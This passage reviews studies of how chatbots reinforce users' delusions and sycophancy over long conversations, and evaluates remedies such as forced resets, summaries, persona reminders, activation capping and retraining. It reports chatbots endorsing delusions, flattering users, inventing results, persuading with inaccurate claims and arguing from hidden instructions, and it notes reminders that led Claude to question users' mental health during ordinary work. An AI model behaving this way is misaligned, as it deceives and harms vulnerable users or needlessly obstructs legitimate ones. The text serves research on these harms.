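Mehta and colleagues conclude that users tend to set off a delusion and that the chatbot then keeps it going. The chatbot's influence on itself averaged 1.09, about three times the next highest figure. In 26 percent of the chatbots' messages, it exceeded 2, which is enough to multiply the odds of a delusional reply by more than seven. None of the other influences exceeded 2 in more than 3 percent of messages. The chatbot's self-influence also tended to stay high for longer. Its correlation was detectable up to 17 messages later, compared with 10 for the user's self-influence and 4 for the user's influence on the chatbot.

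Much of this lead comes from chatbots endorsing delusions more often than users did. The average influence on a self-path should be roughly its maximum multiplied by the share of that speaker's messages that were delusional. This gives 3.95 × 0.286, or 1.13, for the chatbot and about 3.0 × 0.153, or 0.46, for the user, both close to the reported averages. If chatbots had endorsed delusions only as often as users did, their average would have been about 0.6, which suggests they were only somewhat more consistent with themselves than users were once frequency is accounted for.

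Mehta and colleagues also tested whether chatbots influenced users at all, since the chatbots might only have echoed delusions that users already had. They removed the path from chatbot to user and fitted the model again. The full model predicted the users' messages significantly better (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom). So the chatbot's messages help predict what the user says next, even after accounting for what the user said before. Statisticians call this Granger causality. The log-likelihood improved by only about 1 percent, but with so many messages, even a modest improvement is easy to detect.

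### Why prediction isn't proof

Granger causality, despite its name, doesn't establish that one thing causes another. A shared topic could produce the same pattern, because the model has a separate starting level for each person but not for each conversation.

Suppose a user has two equally long conversations with a chatbot. The chatbot endorses a delusion in 60 percent of its replies in the first, about a secret theory of physics, and in 5 percent in the second, about cooking. Within each conversation, the replies don't influence one another. In the combined logs, a reply that endorses a delusion is still followed by another such reply 56 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for a reply that doesn't. Even without any self-influence, the difference is about 1.5 log-odds, larger than the 0.95 estimated from the real logs.

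The short half-life is some evidence against this explanation. If a fixed topic accounted for everything, a reply from twenty turns ago would be about as informative as the latest one. But real conversations change topic, and changes every few turns could also produce a short half-life.

Custom instructions, which a user can write to apply to every chat, and stored memories are another possible cause. A user who has asked ChatGPT to speak as an awakened being will get similar replies throughout, even if no reply influences the next. The user's conviction may also matter, but the labels don't measure it. A hesitant claim and a fervent one both count as 1, so when a user becomes more fervent, the model's estimate of the effect of the chatbot's earlier replies may include the effect of that change.

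The labels could exaggerate the persistence. The labeling model was given the three messages before each one it labeled, and a reply such as "Yes, exactly" can only count as delusional because of what came before it, so the model's mistakes may come in streaks. Mistakes were fairly common, since most human raters disagreed with about a quarter of the delusional labels it gave to chatbot messages and a third of those it gave to user messages.

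Mehta and colleagues acknowledge these limits on causal claims and note that deliberately drawing people into delusions would be unethical. But researchers could test the chatbot's influence on itself without new users by replacing the delusional replies in the existing transcripts with neutral text of the same length, as Li and colleagues did with ordinary tasks. Li and colleagues' results make self-influence in these logs plausible, but its size is much less certain.

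The study can't show whether the amount of text matters, because it counts messages, not words. A five-word reply and a 900-word essay count equally toward influence. The chatbots sent only 16 percent more messages than the users, so by that count there was hardly any imbalance. The result therefore supports the content explanation, and it would be the same if both speakers had written equally long messages.

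### Does a longer reply persuade people more?

The chatbot's influence on the user had the weakest immediate effect in the logs, but the model did not account for length there either. A user who reads ten times as much as they write might be swayed by the quantity alone. Persuasion experiments can test this with harmless topics and random assignment.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study, with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. The researchers told each model to persuade the person using one of several strategies, such as storytelling, appeals to moral values, or facts and evidence.

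Telling models to use facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Across the strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of opinion change. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, but this estimate is imprecise, with an uncertainty range of 0.05 to 0.99.

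A conversation was also 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a single 200-word message. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, so people presumably read much more than 200 words, but the chatbot could also answer their particular objections. The comparison doesn't show which of these mattered.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, came closer to testing the imbalance. They matched chatbots against elite debaters, including four world champions. The chatbots won, but they wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. In one version, the researchers limited the chatbots to about 55 words per reply and made them wait around 92 seconds before each one. The chatbots then did no better than the debaters, who had by then received coaching.

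In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) also shortened a chatbot's replies, in conversations meant to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. People gave ratings from 0 to 100 in both experiments, but the conspiracy theory figures show the drop in belief from before the conversation to after it, while the political figures show the difference in agreement with a policy between people the chatbot tried to persuade and a control group. The table is therefore useful only for comparing the long and short versions within each experiment.

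| Experiment | Chatbot's words | Factual claims per conversation | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories, usual replies | 1,226 per conversation | 26 | 10.9 |
| Conspiracy theories, short replies | 588 per conversation | 18 | 13.8 |
| Political issues, usual replies | 294 per reply | 37 | About 14 |
| Political issues, short and slow replies | 55 per reply | 12 | About 10 |

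Halving the text did not detectably reduce persuasion in the first experiment, while cutting it by four fifths reduced the effect by about 30 percent in the second. The number of claims may explain the difference. The shorter replies contained a third fewer claims in the first experiment and two thirds fewer in the second. When Hackenburg and colleagues put both measures into one analysis, the number of claims was more closely related to persuasion than the number of words. The delay in the second experiment could also have contributed, since a slow partner may be less engaging or easier to argue with.

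Two other results from Costello and colleagues suggest that content matters more than quantity. When they told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. In a second experiment, one tailored message had about 79 percent of the effect of a full conversation. But length could still have a modest effect, because their tests could reliably detect only large differences. They could reliably detect the impact of halving the replies only if it removed more than half of the effect on belief.

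The imbalance can therefore affect a reader indirectly, because a longer reply has room for more claims, and those claims don't have to be true to have an effect. In the 2025 experiments, only 62 percent of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. In the 2026 experiments, people could barely tell when a chatbot or human partner was making inaccurate claims. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). This matters in cases like Brooks's, in which ChatGPT kept giving him invented results that he couldn't check.

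In these experiments, the chatbot had a position to argue for, often against the person's own, whereas in a delusional spiral it mostly agrees with the user and adds to what they already believe. People may be less critical of claims that support their own ideas, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Do small doses add up?

The effects of a single conversation fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the change remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again after five to ten months, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a long conversation, the chatbot can repeat and extend its claims every day, so its influence might build up instead of fading.

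Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied 3,160 American voters who used the researchers' own chatbot for everyday tasks. For some voters, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this group's opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group's opinions moved by 0.36, about ten times as much, after a single openly persuasive conversation.

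The chatbot mentioned basic income, the subject of its hidden arguments, in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people never saw it do so. Weekly surveys showed no growing effect. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings for the arguments later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The experiment shows that people can read a chatbot's text for weeks without changing their minds on a subject it seldom discusses, but it can't show what effect hundreds of persuasive conversations would have, because even the people with the most openings averaged fewer than two.

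### What changes after weeks with a chatbot?

Other trials measured feelings and relationships more than opinions. In early 2025, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less socially active, after the researchers adjusted for their levels at the start.

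This doesn't show that the extra time was the cause. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke, but people chose how long to chat, and those who were becoming lonelier may have chatted more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* is a later analysis of the same trial.

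 Emotional support from the chatbot shifted people's preferences towards it even when they hadn't chosen to seek it, according to that 2026 analysis.

Averages may also hide the people most affected. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges.

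In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,364 Americans either discuss personal problems every other day for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or use none. The sycophantic chatbot made people feel more understood than the neutral one did, and the gap widened over time. By the end, its users were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. But they didn't become more certain of their views over the three weeks, and were no more certain than people who used the neutral chatbot.

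The researchers erased the chat history after every conversation, so the chatbot's earlier text can't explain why users felt increasingly understood. That change must have happened in the users. Erasing the history also meant that the trial couldn't capture a chatbot and a user escalating together over weeks.

One trial did find a change in the belief that AI is actually conscious, which often appears in the harmful logs. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it encourage a relationship with the user more or less strongly. About 2,000 British adults each talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At the end, the belief was 4.93 points higher on a 100-point scale among people with the relationship-seeking versions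 than among those with the relationship-avoiding ones.

In a separate group that had only one conversation, the difference a month later was 0.88 points, which could be due to chance. Repeated contact may therefore matter, although Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or many. Everyone in the four-week trial had the same schedule, so the chatbot's manner must have caused the difference there.

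All of these trials involved far less chatbot use than a severe spiral does. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the four weeks. Brooks spent about 300 hours with ChatGPT in three weeks, roughly 120 times as long.

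## Do new sessions, summaries and other remedies help?

A user who suspects that a conversation has gone wrong can start a new one. This removes both the chatbot's old replies and the user's messages from the context, so it should help whether the cause was length or content. It does little about the imbalance itself, because the chatbot's share of the text is close to its usual level again after the first reply. If that share were the cause, the user would have to start over with almost every message.

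### When Microsoft limited chats to five questions

Microsoft tried forced resets in February 2023, soon after it launched Bing Chat, which was built on an OpenAI model. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or reply in a tone the company hadn't intended. Microsoft's explanation, quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior*, was that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes took on the tone of the user's questions.

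A second post, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, announced a limit of five exchanges per session and 50 per day. After the fifth exchange, the user had to clear the context and begin a new topic. Microsoft said that most people found their answer within five exchanges and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

Microsoft soon relaxed the limits. A few days after imposing them, it wrote that a handful of cases had prompted the limits and that many users wanted longer chats back. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reported an increase to six exchanges per session. According to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023), the limits rose to 20 per session and 200 per day in March, then to 30 and 300 in June. OnMSFT's *Microsoft executive says nobody hits the conversation limit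 of 30* (2023) reported that the limit of 30 still applied in October, when a Microsoft executive said that nobody reached it.

Conversation length may not have been the only problem. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* says that Bing sometimes confused its own answers with search results and users' questions. Microsoft added tags that marked who had said what, then raised the limits. If the tags helped, the short sessions had made a labeling fault less noticeable without fixing it, and that fault grew worse with length. But Microsoft's posts give no measurements from before and after either change, so we can't tell how much the tags or the limits helped.

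Bing's original limits would have greatly changed Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT. He averaged about 240 exchanges a day, nearly five times Bing's first daily limit. ChatGPT told him he had "pierced the veil" after about 18 exchanges, by which time Bing would have made him start over three times. But under the June 2023 limits, he could have reached that point in one session and kept up his daily average.

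### What survives a new session

The best evidence that a fresh start helps comes from two experiments described earlier. Claude Opus 4.5 seldom flattered people in fresh conversations but usually failed to stop when it took over a conversation where the flattery had already begun. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm less often when its context held hundreds of earlier messages. But neither experiment had people start over, and a real user brings several things into a new session.

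| What survives | How it reaches the new session | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | The service adds notes or excerpts from earlier chats | Deleting the memories or turning memory off |
| Custom instructions | The service adds them to every chat | Editing them |
| Old text | The user pastes it in | Leaving it out |
| The user's beliefs | They shape the next message | Convincing evidence from outside the chat |

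Memory could make a new session worse than the old one. In the test by Jain and colleagues, a short memory profile made Claude Sonnet 4's advice far more sycophantic than the full conversation did. The profile came with an instruction to personalize, which may explain much of the difference, but a chat service might give a similar instruction.

Starting a new session can't help much if the user's first message is meant to bring back the old conversation. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, some people used ritual messages to restore a chatbot's persona in a new conversation.

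The user's beliefs are the hardest thing to reset. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot even though every conversation started with an empty history. Someone already convinced of a theory can also describe it so persuasively that a fresh chatbot goes along with it, as Gemini did the first time Brooks asked.

### What a reset can cost

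The most obvious drawback of starting a new session is lost work. The user has to explain the task again, and anything that existed only in the chatbot's replies is gone unless somebody copies it. This matters much more for a month-long project than for a question about dinner.

A reset can also distress people who are attached to a chatbot. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a companion, and the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. That was a change of model, but people who value the shared history of a long conversation may feel a similar loss when they start a new one.

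The most serious drawback of forced resets is that a hard limit could cut off a person who has just said that they want to die. A reset also removes any warning signs from earlier in the conversation, which OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to consider when it judges a later request. A service that forces resets would need some way to pass those signs on, so the new session would not start completely empty.

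### Shortening the history without starting over

Other remedies keep the conversation going but change what the model reads, what it's told or how it works. Researchers have tested most of them on task accuracy or on how well a model keeps a persona, and a remedy that improves math answers may not reduce flattery.

| Remedy | What the main tests measured | Tests on delusion or sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
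| Compaction | Persona in coding sessions | None |
| Leaving out or summarizing replies | Task accuracy, quality of answers | None |
| Rebuilding the task from the user's messages | Task accuracy, quality of answers | None |
| Repeating the user's facts | Task accuracy | None |
| Reminding the model of its persona | Persona | None |
| Activation capping | Harmful answers, general ability | A few replayed conversations |
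| Training on complete versions of a task | Task accuracy | None |

Compaction might act as a partial reset because it replaces most of the chatbot's earlier words with a summary. Ding and colleagues tested this by comparing Claude Sonnet 5's persona drift just before and just after 169 compactions that occurred naturally in 42 of their 57 agent sessions. On average, the drift gap fell by only 0.03 points on the 3-point scale.

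The researchers decided in advance to treat any change within 0.08 points as no meaningful difference. But Sonnet 5's average gap was only 0.17 points, so a change of 0.08 would be nearly half of it. The result therefore rules out a full reset more firmly than a partial one. In the long session they studied with four older Claude models, the gap rose after a compaction about as often as it fell.

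We would expect this if agentic work in general causes the drift. Even text from an unrelated coding session shifted the models' answers, so the first few steps after a compaction could bring the drift back.

Summaries can also preserve mistakes. In November 2026, researchers at the University of California, San Diego and Microsoft Research published *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, which tests ways of editing the conversation history on tasks where the user reveals the facts one message at a time. In one test, a model condensed this history at every turn, with instructions to preserve its content faithfully. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.4-mini then got right.

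| What the model read | Database queries | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 56 | 83 |
| Faithful summary | 48 to 53 | 79 to 80 |
| User's messages only | 69 | not given |
| Conversation rebuilt from the user's messages | 76 | 92 |

The summaries didn't help and may have done slight harm. The researchers checked 340 of them and found none that pointed out an error by the chatbot. When a summary accurately records a wrong assumption, it also passes that assumption on.

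Yet in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, one-sentence summaries of the chatbot's replies often worked as well as the full text, or better. The kind of conversation probably explains the difference. Over a third of the later messages in those everyday chats made sense on their own, so a mistake in an old reply was often irrelevant to the next one. In the piece-by-piece tasks, every answer depends on all the facts, so a wrong assumption keeps causing errors until it is removed. A one-sentence summary also leaves out more of the old reply than a summary meant to keep everything.

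Another weakness of compaction is that it usually starts when the context is nearly full, but the damage can start with the first reply. The San Diego and Microsoft researchers rebuilt an existing method that condenses the history every few turns and found that it edited only 6 of the 107 database conversations. When they made it act earlier, accuracy fell to 48 percent.

### Leaving out replies only when they aren't needed

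Only some messages depend on the chatbot's earlier replies. A user who writes "the second reference isn't working" is referring to something the chatbot wrote, while a request for a new recipe may need no history. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* presents a filter that determines, for each message, whether to include GPT-5.2's earlier replies in the model's input.

They trained a classifier to estimate P, the probability that a judge would prefer the answer written with the full history. It uses the type of request, the length of the history, and numerical summaries of what the message and history are about. The filter then subtracts a penalty for long histories:

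score = P − λ × (length of the chatbot's earlier replies / average length)

The method keeps the chatbot's replies if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose λ is 0.1, the threshold is 0.2, and the classifier estimates P at 0.35. If the history has average length, the score is 0.25 and the replies stay. If the history is three times as long, the score is 0.05 and the model receives only the user's messages.

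At one setting, the filter kept more than 99 percent of the performance of the full history while using 87 percent of the tokens, so it saves money without making answers noticeably better. The researchers designed it that way, training the classifier to treat cases where the judge had no preference as reasons to leave out the old replies. A filter meant to reduce flattery would need to be trained on a different question, such as whether the old replies make the next one more flattering.

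### Rebuilding the conversation from what the user said

The remedy that did best in the table of database and code results tries to repair the history. Before the chatbot replies, a separate model works through these steps:

1. It reads only the user's messages and writes a complete description of the task.
2. It compares the chatbot's earlier replies with this description and lists what they got right and wrong.
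3. If it finds a problem, a program replaces the conversation with the task description and a restatement of the correct work, followed by the user's latest message.

On three of four kinds of task, a version of this method achieved 55 to 84 percent of the gain from removing the model's own replies entirely. On database queries, it did better than removing them. Most of these tasks were chosen because the model had failed them, which tends to exaggerate improvement. The gains in the earlier table, however, come from sets that were not selected this way. The gain in math is less convincing, because in a related test 47 percent of the task descriptions already contained the answer.

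The first step works only if the separate model can't see the chatbot's replies. When the researchers let it see them, accuracy fell from 80 to 40 percent in math and from 53 to 11 percent in code. The chatbot scored higher with no help (60 and 16 percent). Telling the model to ignore the replies didn't solve the problem. These results come from single runs on small sets of tasks, but the drops are large.

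Laban and colleagues suggest that a user who is stuck should ask the chatbot to consolidate everything the user has said so far, then take the result to a new conversation. This advice is common, but the chatbot writes the summary with its own mistakes still in the conversation, and may repeat them. A user would be safer copying their own messages into the new conversation, or at least checking the summary against them.

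How well the method works also depends on how much the next answer relies on the chatbot's earlier turns. The table gives GPT-5.4's scores on three kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | Full history | Chatbot's replies removed | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts given one message at a time | 60 | 75 | 77 |
| User and chatbot working on a problem together | 55 | 60 | 63 |
| Phone-company support with diagnostic tools | 68 | 0 | 58 |

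The differences in the second row amount to at most three problems out of 40, so they could be due to chance. In the third row, the chatbot needs the results of checks it has already run, which appear only in its own turns. Without them, it kept repeating the checks until it ran out of steps, and every model tested scored zero. Rebuilding avoided the zero scores but did no better than keeping the full history.

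Results on real WildChat conversations are less certain. GPT-5-mini, acting as judge, usually preferred the rebuilt version's replies to those written from the full history. But in a separate check, three other judges preferred the replies written from the user's messages alone.

The study also tested which parts of a history do harm. The researchers picked 111 passages from the chatbot's replies in 30 conversations and reran the final answer with and without each one. Removing a typical passage made almost no difference. Sixteen passages changed accuracy by 25 percentage points or more, compared with about nine expected by chance. This fits the earlier finding by Li and colleagues that a few replies cause most of the harm. However, the rebuilding method doesn't pick out the harmful passages. It discarded nearly all of the chatbot's text, including every passage that had been useful.

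Rebuilding would be harder in a delusional spiral. The method assumes that the user's messages describe the task correctly, which is reasonable when the user wants a database query. But if a user believes he has broken the world's encryption, a description drawn only from his messages would contain the same belief.

### Repeating what the user said

A simpler remedy is to keep the whole history and repeat the important parts. Laban and colleagues tested a version in which each new message from the user also restates every earlier fact. GPT-4o-mini's average score rose from 50 to 62, and GPT-4o's rose from 59 to 65. Both scores were still below the 87 and 93 that the models had reached when they received everything in one message.

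The researchers describe this as recovering 15 to 20 percent of the loss. GPT-4o recovered 18 percent, but by the same calculation GPT-4o-mini recovered 31 percent. Most of the loss remained in both cases. Repetition gives the user's words a larger share of the text, so repetition should have helped more if the imbalance were the main cause of the damage. The old replies, including any false assumptions in them, were still in the conversation.

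### Reminding the model who it is

A reminder addresses the model's behavior rather than the facts of a task. Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, using GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four models rated how strongly the student showed 18 symptoms, for a total between 0 and 54. A falling score meant that the model was drifting out of character.

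Some conversations got a reminder on a fixed schedule. In others, a program added one only when the score had moved too far from its starting level. The reminder was either the full character description or two sentences telling the model to remember it. In another version, a separate model identified which symptoms had become too weak or too strong and wrote a specific correction. Each reminder applied only to the next reply and was then removed from the context.

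| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of later drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, when needed | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, when needed | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, when needed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Waiting to send a reminder until the character had drifted gave no overall advantage over sending reminders on a schedule. It also took more reminders, typically four or five general ones per conversation instead of three. The reminder's content mattered much more than its timing.

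The 87 percent figure covers only the period after reminders could begin to work. Over the whole conversation, the score fell by 7.7 points with specific corrections and 19.9 without any reminder, so the corrections made the drop about 61 percent smaller. The corrections also had an unfair advantage, because the model writing them received scores for the same 18 symptoms that the researchers used to judge success.

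The reminder's effect wore off quickly. With the two-sentence reminder on its fixed schedule, the score fell about half a point over a stretch that included a reminder and nearly 5 points over one that didn't. Some of that difference comes from the steep decline at the start, before any reminders. Still, the difference suggests a service would have to keep reminding the model throughout a long conversation.

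These characters probably drifted toward the model's ordinary manner, while a chatbot in a delusional spiral drifts away from it. A reminder might work better in a spiral because it would reinforce behavior the developer had already trained, or worse because the user would be pushing in the other direction. The study didn't test either possibility.

Ding and colleagues tried to bring models back to their ordinary manner after a long coding session by inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens. In it, they told the model that it was an AI with no aesthetic preferences and no opinions about the user, then showed it the format for a brief answer. For nearly all 23 models, the answers to personal questions returned almost to the top of the scale.

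This result is less impressive than it seems because the model is asked questions such as which programming language it likes best just after a reminder that it has no preferences. Models that had barely drifted also moved to the top of the scale, so the reminder wasn't specifically repairing drift. On other tests of whether models kept to a strict format, the reminder improved compliance by 8.1 percentage points, but an exchange with the same structure that didn't mention the persona worked just as well.

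### Holding the model in its normal range

Activation capping changes the model's internal state directly. Lu and colleagues used the Assistant Axis, their measure of how closely a model's activity resembles its default character. If the activity falls below a set level on that axis, the method pushes it back up to that level. In symbols,

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where h is the model's activity at one layer, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 10. At position 7, the formula adds 3 units of v and the position becomes 10. At position 12, nothing changes, so the method leaves the model alone while it is behaving normally.

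The researchers applied capping to 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested 1,100 prompts that tell a model to play a character likely to answer a harmful request. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent, so roughly a quarter to a third of the prompts would still succeed. It did not lower overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence.

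Capping is the only remedy in the table that has been tested on delusion. It kept Qwen's answers measured in the replayed conversation about AI consciousness and led Qwen to steer the user toward healthier behavior. In another conversation, Qwen without capping promised an isolated user that it would always be there. With capping, it still offered support but suggested contact with other people. Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, but when capped it recognized signs of serious distress.

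These examples are encouraging but few. The researchers checked their chosen settings against the same case studies, so the cases aren't an independent test. The user's messages stayed the same in each replay, although a real user might have pushed harder after a cooler reply. Users can't apply the method to ChatGPT or Claude because it requires access to the model's internal activity.

Capping may not fix every kind of drift. Ding and colleagues tried a related adjustment, which restored Qwen's position on the axis but not its answers to personal questions. A model could also flatter people while staying in its ordinary assistant character, because agreeableness is part of that character.

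### Training a model to look past its own mistakes

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, tried to make models less dependent on their earlier replies. They trained Qwen3-8B on math problems using two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher sees the whole problem in one message and stays fixed throughout training. The student gets the same facts over several messages, with its own premature replies in between.

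Once the student has all the facts, it writes an answer. At each token, the researchers compare the student's probabilities for the next token with those the teacher would give if it had written the same words so far. The difference is

D = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x))

where p(x) is the student's probability for token x, q(x) is the teacher's, and the sum covers all possible tokens. D is 0 when the two agree. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the student gives the wrong one a probability of 60 percent and the teacher gives it 10 percent, D is about 0.75. If training lowers the student's figure to 20 percent, D falls to about 0.04. The teacher knows nothing extra about the problem. It simply hasn't read the student's earlier guesses.

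After this training, accuracy on math problems given piece by piece rose from 65.9 to 82.5 percent, while accuracy on problems given all at once stayed at 90.2 percent. The training used only math, but the average score on five other kinds of task also rose, from 36.9 to 49.8, so the model seems to have learned a more general skill at using the conversation history.

The researchers then put a wrong solution into the context on purpose:

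| Context | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| Wrong solution in the chatbot's earlier turn | 33.0% | 89.3% |
| Wrong answer suggested by the user | 63.1% | 88.3% |

The untrained model lost almost two thirds of its accuracy when the mistake appeared in the chatbot's own turn. After training, it lost about 1 percentage point. The two kinds of mistake had different formats, so the table can't show whether the model relies more on its own text than on the user's. But it shows that training can remove much of the harm from a bad reply without removing the reply or reducing the imbalance.

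Lin and colleagues also tried instructing the untrained model to reset before answering, which raised its accuracy on the piece-by-piece problems from 65.9 to 72.8 percent. Telling it to wait until it had all the facts raised accuracy only to 67.0 percent. Telling the model to start afresh therefore helps somewhat even when the old text is still there, but much less than training does.

A model trained this way might ignore its earlier replies even when they are useful. In one test where the model needed something from its own earlier turn, it did as well as on the original problems. The researchers used this method only on models with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently.

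A developer might adapt the method to flattery by training a model deep in a flattering conversation to answer as it would in a new one. But it would be hard to decide what to include in the new conversation, where the model acts as the teacher. A math problem can be stated completely and neutrally, but someone's account of their own discovery usually can't. If the teacher is given the user's enthusiastic messages, its answers may be flattering too.

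### Would shorter replies help?

Shorter replies would reduce the imbalance most directly, but there is little evidence that they help. Laban and colleagues found lower scores in runs with longer replies, but the failures could have made the replies longer. In the persuasion experiments, shorter replies reduced a chatbot's influence mainly when they also contained far fewer claims. Shortening a reply also does little to make it safer if it still tells someone "you've made a historic discovery."

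Shorter replies could still help a reader keep up. A person who gets 50 words at a time has a better chance of noticing a false claim than one who gets 400. The tests of delusion described earlier compared models and histories but didn't try shorter versions of the same replies, so they don't measure how much this would matter.

### What products and laws do now

In August 2025, OpenAI began suggesting breaks to ChatGPT users during long sessions. A break can affect the user, but it doesn't change the context, so the chatbot's earlier replies are still there when the user returns to the conversation.

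Anthropic reminds the model instead. In its published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the company tells Claude that it may forget its instructions in a long conversation and that Anthropic may add reminders to the end of the user's message. Users obtained copies of such reminders in 2025, which included instructions to avoid flattery, assess theories critically and watch for signs of mania or psychosis. Some people complained that Claude had started to question their mental health during ordinary work. The experiment by Leins and colleagues suggests that a general reminder of this kind would slow drift without stopping it, and that a correction of the chatbot's latest mistake might work better.

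In August 2025, Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation. The company intended this for rare cases of persistent abuse, mainly out of concern for the model's possible welfare. It told Claude not to use the feature when someone might be about to harm themselves or others. After Claude ends a conversation, the user can immediately start a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. A polite user in a delusional spiral would be unlikely to trigger the feature.

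New York and California require companion chatbots, which are built to meet a person's social needs or sustain a relationship, to give some users reminders. New York's law took effect in November 2025. As enacted, it requires a notice that the user isn't talking to a human at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours while the interaction continues. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires a reminder every three hours only for users the company knows to be minors, telling them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Both laws also require a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. A general assistant such as ChatGPT may not meet either law's definition of a companion chatbot.

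None of the trials with real users described earlier tested these notices, so their effect is hard to judge. Brooks's case suggests that they can come too late and correct a belief the user doesn't hold. At his average pace, he would have received about 10,000 words from ChatGPT before the first three-hour notice, and ChatGPT had told him he'd "pierced the veil" after roughly an hour's worth of messages. Over 300 hours, he could have seen as many as 100 notices that ChatGPT wasn't human, but he already knew that and still believed it was right about his mathematics.

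A notice that the chatbot is an AI may do even less for people who believe it has become conscious, an idea suggested in about half of the harmful chat logs. They already accept that it isn't human, which is part of why the idea excites them.
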